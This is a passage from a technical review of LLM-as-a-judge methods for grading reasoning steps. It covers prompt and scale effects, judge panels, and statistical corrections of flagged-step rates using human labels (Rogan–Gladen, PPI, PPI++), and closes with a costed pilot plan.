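A related test in CALM breaks the reasoning in the better answer but keeps the correct final result, so a judge that relies only on the result would not change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median model lowered the probability of the broken answer by 0.83, so these models detected bad reasoning even when the result was correct. However, the flaws were deliberate, and subtler ones may be easier to miss.

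When a judge grades every step in one call, its earlier verdicts can influence the later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether leaving a previous score in the prompt affects the next score, and concludes that it compromises the judge's independence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that checked for itself that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge still failed the run after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of the 0.99 it gave without that assessment. Both papers concern judgements of whole outputs, so the size of the effect on step verdicts is unknown.

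### The rating scale

Judges can also give different grades when only the scale changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models and twelve graduate students rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

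These differences are small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest with 0–10, the scale that did worst overall. Each model's ratings were also inconsistent across scales, mostly on subjective tasks. The average correlation across a model's three ratings was 0.95 for detecting toxic text and 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that inconsistency is probably sampling variance, because the models ran at temperature 1.

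Li and colleagues did not test a binary scale, and they allowed fractional scores on all three scales they tested. But their results suggest that an evaluator should not treat a yes-or-no verdict as a 0–10 rating cut at 5. A yes-or-no question makes the judge decide how serious a problem must be for a step to count as flawed. If the prompt does not specify this, the judge may use a different threshold from the annotators, and averaging its verdicts will not correct the difference.

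### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning seems to make judges less sensitive to some irrelevant features. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that turning on a model's thinking mode made its verdicts more robust to every bias tested, including length and claimed majority opinion. With thinking off, changing the length left the model's verdict the same in only about 74% of cases.

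Results were less favourable for grading mathematics. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) compared prompts on two sets of human-graded competition solutions. Letting the judge reason freely before grading often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly affect its performance. Prescribing the structure of the reasoning restored agreement with human graders and often improved it, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

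The two studies measured different things, since a judge can ignore padding and still reason differently each time it checks a proof. Evaluators who cannot switch off a judge's thinking can still structure its written answer, for example by prompting it to name the earlier results a step relies on and redo the inference before giving a verdict.

The most dependable prompt in *Rethinking LLM Judges* had the judge compare the solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three for all five models tested and first for three of them. A reference gives the judge information that repeated calls cannot, but it requires a correct solution to be available already.

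### Separating the prompt from the item

*Item response theory*, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can also separate the effect of a prompt from the quality of the item. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, graded the same items with an original prompt and three small variations: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For a binary step verdict, their model would be

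P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is how flawed the step appears to the judge, which is the same for every wording. Each wording has its own b, the level of θ above which the judge is more likely than not to flag the step, and its own a, which sets how sharply the probability of a flag rises around that level. If θ = 0.5 and a = 2, the judge flags the step with probability 0.73 under a wording with b = 0, and with probability 0.27 under a wording that sets a stricter standard of proof (b = 1). A majority vote over many calls would flag the step with the first wording and pass it with the second.

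Choi and colleagues use two measures to check a judge. The first is how much the spread of quality among items with the same rating varies between wordings. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the estimated θ that reflects real differences between items. They require a marginal reliability of at least 0.7.

Two of the tests used binary scales. None of the seven judges reached the required reliability when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, scoring from 0.34 to 0.53. All seven scored between 0.70 and 0.73 when judging whether a reply was grounded in the facts supplied, but only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick also gave sufficiently similar results across wordings. Reliability was higher, from 0.83 to 0.93, for ratings of a summary's relevance on a five-point scale. Binary verdicts tend to be less reliable on this measure because each one carries less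 information.

The method cannot detect an error that the judge makes under every wording of the prompt. If every wording leads the judge to overlook the same division by zero, for example, the model estimates a low θ for that step and indicates no problem with the prompts. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimates with human ratings in a separate stage.

### Rewording between calls

Repeating one prompt measures the flagging probability for that prompt more and more precisely, including any bias the wording introduces. Let τ² be the variance of p between wordings, and m the average of p(1 − p) within them. Measured around the average p over all wordings, the variance of a k-call average is

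one wording throughout: τ² + m/k

a newly drawn wording for each call: (τ² + m)/k.

Suppose the two wordings in the example are equally common. With five calls, the variance is 0.093 if every call uses the same wording and 0.050 if each call draws its wording at random. With twenty calls, the variances are 0.063 and 0.013. Varying the wording at random therefore makes part of the systematic error average out like sampling variance, without any extra calls.

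Prompt wording affects step verdicts. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction moved a judge's ProcessBench score by up to 3 or 4 points, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* a second prompt changed 5 of 20 majority outcomes. But including a poor wording moves the average away from the correct verdict. When Liu and colleagues added reworded prompts to their JudgeMoE panel, its agreement with human scores fell slightly. An evaluator should therefore test each wording on labelled steps before including it in the average. Placing the sentence that changes after the trace may preserve the discount for reusing the same input.

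Rewording the prompt does not correct errors that occur with every wording. For example, if a judge is biased against long steps under every prompt, that bias will remain.

### Hiding irrelevant features

A feature the judge never sees cannot affect its verdict, so removing names, expert labels and earlier scores prevents errors like the one in the database example, and it needs no extra model call. It does not remove self-preference, as Ansari and colleagues showed, because the author's style remains in the text. Rewriting each step in a neutral style might remove more of the self-preference, but it needs another model call and could fix an error in the step or introduce a new one.

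Other features are hard to hide without also hiding useful context. Judging each step in its own call keeps earlier verdicts out of the prompt, and cutting off the trace after that step hides the final answer. But hiding the rest of the solution made GPT-5.4 mini a worse judge in Barkallah and colleagues' tests.

Hiding the earlier steps from the judge can make it less accurate. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues replaced those steps in the prompt with labelled examples from other problems, accuracy was 55.0%. Restoring the earlier steps raised it to 69.9%. So although the judge was too strict late in a trace, showing it less of the trace would probably reduce its accuracy overall.

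### Judges from different developers

A panel of judges from several developers reduces self-preference, because only some of its members share a family with the model that wrote the text. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from five families on the instruction-following criteria. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, but did not eliminate it. Most of the improvement came from including good judges rather than from the variety of families. An evaluator who knows which model wrote the traces can avoid much of the self-preference more cheaply by choosing a single judge from another family.

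A mixed panel protects much less against biases its members share. In Lukassen and colleagues' test of emotional tone, the item accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the language-model judges changed their verdicts, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. All five 2026 judges were also biased against padding, so a majority vote among them would keep that bias.

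A panel of models from several developers can cost less than repeating one judge. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 1,000 comparisons by each of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $11.35 in total, while three rounds with Sonnet alone would cost $21.84. The panel's main drawback is that weaker models can make its verdicts worse, as happened on Hard2Verify when other models were added to GPT-5.4.

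## Correcting a judge with human labels

Rewording prompts and mixing judges don't remove a bias shared by all the prompts and judges. To measure that bias, an evaluator can have experts label a sample of steps and estimate how often the judge misses flaws and how often it flags sound steps. The evaluator can then use these error rates to correct the judge's estimate of the share of flawed steps.

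### From flagged steps to flawed steps

Let s be the true share of flawed steps, R the judge's error recall and A its acceptance rate. The judge flags a fraction R of the flawed steps and a fraction 1 − A of the correct ones, so the share it flags is

F = Rs + (1 − A)(1 − s).

Solving for s gives

s = (F + A − 1) / (R + A − 1).

Suppose a judge with R = 0.7 and A = 0.9 flags 30% of steps. Then s = 0.2/0.6, or one third. In a set of 900 steps, that means 300 are flawed. The judge flags 210 of these and 60 of the 600 correct steps, for a total of 270 flags, or 30%.

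The raw share is slightly too low here because the 90 missed flaws outnumber the 60 false flags. With the same judge, missed flaws and false flags would cancel out if 25% of steps were flawed. Below 25%, the raw share is too high, so if 5% of steps were flawed, the judge would flag 13%.

The correction becomes unstable when R and A sum to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If they sum to 1, the judge flags flawed and correct steps equally often, so its flags contain no information about s. On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 had an error recall of 14.1% and an acceptance rate of 98.2%, which sum to 1.123. Correcting its flag rate with those values gives the true share of flawed steps, 42%. But if the labelled sample had underestimated the acceptance rate by one point, the corrected share would be 37%, and if it had overestimated the rate by one point, the share would be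 46%. For the judge with R = 0.7 and A = 0.9, the same mistake changes the result by only about one point.

### How precise the corrected share is

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and add a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty, the judged steps and the labelled ones. With n judged steps, m₁ labelled steps that are flawed and m₀ that are correct, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

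[F(1 − F)/n + s²R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − s)²A(1 − A)/m₀] / (R + A − 1)².

Before calculating the interval, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. Otherwise, a judge that made no mistakes on a small sample would appear perfectly accurate, with no uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw share almost never did.

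The example has 10,000 judged steps and 300 labelled ones, of which 100 are flawed. The corrected share of flawed steps is 33%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 40%. The labelled sample accounts for 95% of the variance, so judging more steps would barely narrow the interval. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that labels contributed about 90% of the uncertainty in a study with 1,000 prompts and 50 human labels. Its rule is to divide the budget so that the labels' share of the cost equals their share of the variance.

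#### When counting the labels is better

An evaluator could also ignore the judge and count the flawed steps among the 300 labels. That gives an interval from 28% to 39%, which is narrower than the corrected one.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better, assuming an unlimited supply of judged items. If error recall and acceptance rate are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to do better, even in the best case, where half the items are flawed. If both are 90%, the correction does better when between 17% and 83% of the items are flawed. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

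GPT-5's published rates on Hard2Verify's steps meet the condition, and its corrected share would have about 22% less variance than a count of the same human labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not meet it. If only 5% of steps were flawed, GPT-5 would not meet it either, and the correction would more than double the variance.

#### Which steps to label

The best split between flawed and correct steps depends on where the judge's errors are. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labelled items of each kind, estimate the error rates roughly and then set

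m₁/m₀ ≈ F/(1 − F) × √((1 − R)/(1 − A)).

For the example judge, the ratio is 0.74, or 128 flawed steps and 172 correct ones out of 300. This split reduces the variance by only about 4% compared with a random sample, and it is hard to arrange because nobody knows which steps are flawed until an expert has read them. Choosing steps by the judge's verdict instead would distort the error rates. If experts read mostly flagged steps, they will see few of the flaws the judge missed, and the judge's error recall will look too high unless the evaluator reweights the sample.

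### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled steps are a random sample of the collection, the share of them that are flawed is also an estimate of s, and *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses that information. It takes the share of the collection that the judge flags and adds the difference, on the labelled steps, between the share experts marked as flawed and the share the judge flagged. If the judge flags 30% of the collection, and the experts' share is 3 percentage points higher than the judge's on the labelled steps, the estimate is 33%.

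A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labels instead:

estimate = share flawed among labelled steps + λ × (share flagged among unlabelled steps − share flagged among labelled steps).

The bracket adjusts for a labelled sample that happens to contain unusually many or few flagged steps. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. At λ = 0 the estimate is a plain count of the labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI.

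Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ordinary PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. With binary verdicts and the best λ, PPI++ has the lowest variance possible. Their formulas give these results for the example with 10,000 judged and 300 labelled steps.

| Method | Standard error, points | 95% margin, points |
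|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| Counting the labels | 2.7 | ±5.3 |
| PPI | 2.4 | ±4.7 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.62) | 2.2 | ±4.2 |

With PPI++, the judge makes the 300 labels as informative as about 475.

A weak judge adds much less. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human labels for 10% of roughly 400 to 500 comparisons. The sum of the judges' error recall and acceptance rate was between 1.14 and 1.46. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which makes them nearly useless, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The usual formula for a proportion gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the same 41 to 49 human labels alone, so neither judge seems to have helped.

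#### When the labelled steps come from elsewhere

PPI is more precise because it assumes that the labelled steps resemble the rest of the collection. Suppose the labels come from harder problems, where half the steps are flawed, and the example judge has the same error rates there. The judge flags 40% of the labelled steps, so PPI adds 10 points and puts the share of flawed steps in the collection at 40% instead of 33%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 33%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, since labelled sets are often older than the data they correct.

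This correction assumes that the judge's error recall and acceptance rate are the same on the labelled traces as on the traces being measured, which is doubtful for reasoning steps. In *LUCID*, the judge flagged far more steps near the end of a trace, so labels from short traces would probably overstate its acceptance rate on long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the results. For most evaluators, the simplest solution is to label a random sample of the traces they want to measure and use PPI++.

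### Constraining the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more precise estimates from a small number of labels. Their method chooses the values of s, R and A that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely. Without further restrictions, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. They also require R and A each to lie within a range calculated from the labelled steps, by default a 75% credible interval. If the judge flagged 70 of 100 flawed steps and passed 180 of 200 correct ones, the allowed ranges would be about 64% to 75% for R and 87% to 92% for A.

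The constraint keeps the estimated error rates plausible when labels are scarce, but it introduces bias if the true rates lie outside the ranges. When flaws are rare, errors in the acceptance rate A bias the result most. For example, if 5% of steps are flawed, a small error in A biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in R.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, with open-weight Llama models as judges. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, an improvement equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence did better, lowering the error by up to about 30% when there were few labels. Frontier judges do not provide a confidence score, but the number of times a judge flags a step in repeated calls could be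 used instead. The theory covers only fixed values for R and A, not ranges calculated from the same labels.

### Testing against a limit

An evaluator may only need to know whether the share of flawed steps is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the share of steps the judge would flag at the limit, then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With a limit of 10% flawed steps, the example judge would flag 16% of steps at the limit. If its error rates were known exactly, flagging fewer than 15.4% of 10,000 steps would be enough to pass at the 5% significance level. If the rates are estimated from 300 labelled steps, 30 of them flawed, the flagged share must be below 12.9%, which corresponds to about 5% flawed steps. A test using only the human labels would require fewer than about 7% of the labelled steps to be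 flawed, so using this judge makes the test harder to pass than using the labels alone.

Feng and colleagues also found that variants of PPI were better at recognising models that met the limit. They still prefer their own test because it shows how good the judge is, which helps an evaluator choose between judges.

### Error rates belong to the whole procedure

Changing the prompt, the number of calls or the threshold changes R and A, even for the same model. In the three samples of gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify, a single call flagged 54% of the flawed steps and 7% of the correct ones, while the union rule flagged 74% and 13%. If an evaluator flagged steps with the union rule but corrected the result with the single-call rates, the estimated share of flawed steps would be 68% instead of 42%.

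The evaluator must treat the labelled steps exactly like the rest, except that the number of calls per step can differ when using the plain average of all verdicts, because its expected value is the same for any number of calls. After an update to the judge model, the evaluator must run the new judge on the labelled steps and recalculate the error rates. The experts' labels remain valid for those steps, but if the model that writes the traces has also changed, its errors may be easier or harder to spot, so the evaluator needs labels for new traces.

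Repeated calls can give a more precise estimate from the same human labels if the evaluator keeps the number of calls that flagged each step instead of reducing it to a yes or no. With binary verdicts, PPI++ is equivalent to estimating the share of flawed steps separately among flagged and unflagged steps, then weighting each estimate by the size of its group. The same method works when steps are grouped by their number of flags. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a three-level verdict, estimating each level separately was among the most precise methods.

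The table of flags for gpt-oss-120b shows how much this could help. If judged steps were unlimited and independent, one verdict per step would make 300 human labels as informative as about 415. A majority vote over three calls would raise that only to 420, the union rule to 490, and the full count of flags to 505.

### No corrected verdict on a single step

The correction improves the estimate of the share of flawed steps but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In the example with 900 steps, it shows that the judge missed about 90 flaws among the 630 steps it passed, but not which steps contain them. Every flagged step is assigned the same 78% chance of being flawed, and every unflagged step the same 14% chance. If the judge always overlooks division by zero, the corrected share will include those errors, but the judge will still pass the steps that contain them.

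The formula does not work for a single trace either, because R and A are averages over many traces and the judge may do much better or worse on any one of them. To find the flaws the judge missed, someone has to reread the steps or change the judge.

### Steps on which experts disagree

All these methods treat the gold label as the truth, but some steps have no single right label. One expert may accept a proof step that leaves out a routine argument, another may reject it, and a third may find both verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of variation in human labels: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to choose one answer when several seem reasonable.

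The last of these can make a judge look bad when it has made no clear mistake. Suppose the experts and the judge both find either answer reasonable on 100 borderline steps, but have to choose one. If the experts say "correct" 80% of the time and the judge independently says "flawed" 80% of the time, they will agree on only 32 steps. The correction would treat the other 68 as errors by the judge.

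Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In a test of five commercial models rating comments for toxicity, the judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method chose. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers eleven rating tasks and nine models and reports a largest gap of 31%. Toxicity is more subjective than algebra, so the problem is probably smaller for most reasoning steps, but judging whether a proof has a gap may be similarly subjective.

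For step verdicts, a third option, "either", would record these cases. The evaluator can then calculate the share of flawed steps twice, once counting the "either" steps as flawed and once counting them as correct. If experts mark 85 of 300 steps as flawed and 30 as "either", the share is between 28% and 38%. More labels would not narrow that range, because it reflects an unclear standard rather than a small sample.

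### What binary verdicts reveal without labels

Without gold labels, a flagged share of 30% could mean that a third of the steps are flawed, as in the example, or that only 14% are, if the judge has R = 0.9 and A = 0.8. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that even unlimited data cannot determine which is true, and that adding judges does not generally help.

Binary verdicts can still rank the models that wrote the traces. If the judge has the same error rates for every model and flags flawed steps more often than correct ones, a model with a higher share of flagged steps also has a higher share of flawed steps. A judge that favors its own traces violates the first condition. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models, provided each judge treats all models except itself alike.

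With three or more levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge grades two models' steps as follows:

| Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 40% |
| Doubtful | 60% | 20% |
| Flawed | 20% | 40% |

A sound step scores 2 points, a doubtful one 1 and a flawed one 0. If the judge wrongly calls a third of sound steps doubtful and makes no other mistakes, the true averages are 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B. If it instead calls a third of flawed steps doubtful, the true averages are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs gold labels or prior knowledge of the judge to tell which model is better. This is an argument for yes-or-no verdicts when labels are unavailable, but a finer scale can be useful once the evaluator has labels to calibrate it.

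### A plan for a pilot

Suppose an evaluator wants to know the share of flawed steps in 1,000 traces of about ten steps each.

1. **Label 80 traces chosen at random.** Use 20 of them to choose the procedure and the other 60, about 600 steps, to measure it. Experts should label every step, because they have to read the whole trace anyway, and should not see the judge's verdicts. They can mark a step as flawed, correct or "either". Two experts should label at least some of the traces independently to show how often they disagree. At Hard2Verify's pace, 80 traces take 120 hours to label once and another 84 to review, though easier problems should go faster.

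2. **Call the judge five times on every labelled step.** That makes 4,000 calls, or about $224 at 5.6 cents each. For the first 20 traces, draw up a table of flags like the one for gpt-oss-120b to see whether extra calls would help. Liu found that the ranking of models can change with the number of votes, so candidates need comparing at the number of calls the evaluator will actually use.

3. **Fix the procedure, then measure it.** Choose the model, prompt, number of calls and any threshold on the first 20 traces alone. If the choice is three calls, use the first three verdicts on each step of the other 60 traces, not all five.

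4. **Judge the remaining 920 traces.** With three calls per step, this costs about $1,550. If the first 20 traces show little benefit from repetition, one call per step costs about $515, and the difference may be better spent on labels.

5. **Estimate the share of flawed steps with PPI++.** Calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole traces at random, with replacement, from both the labelled and the unlabelled set. Drawing individual steps would make the interval too narrow.

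If a third of the steps are flawed and labels within a trace have a correlation of 0.3, the 60 traces alone give a 95% margin of about ±7 points. A judge with R = 0.7 and A = 0.9 should reduce that to about ±6, if the clustering affects both estimates equally. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many labelled traces.

The evaluator should report the exact model version, prompt, reasoning effort, number of calls and threshold, and how they chose the labelled traces. They should also report the raw flagged share, as well as the error recall, acceptance rate and corrected share with their intervals. The share of "either" steps should appear next to the corrected share, with the result of counting them each way. Publishing the number of flags for each labelled step would let others try a different threshold without making new calls.
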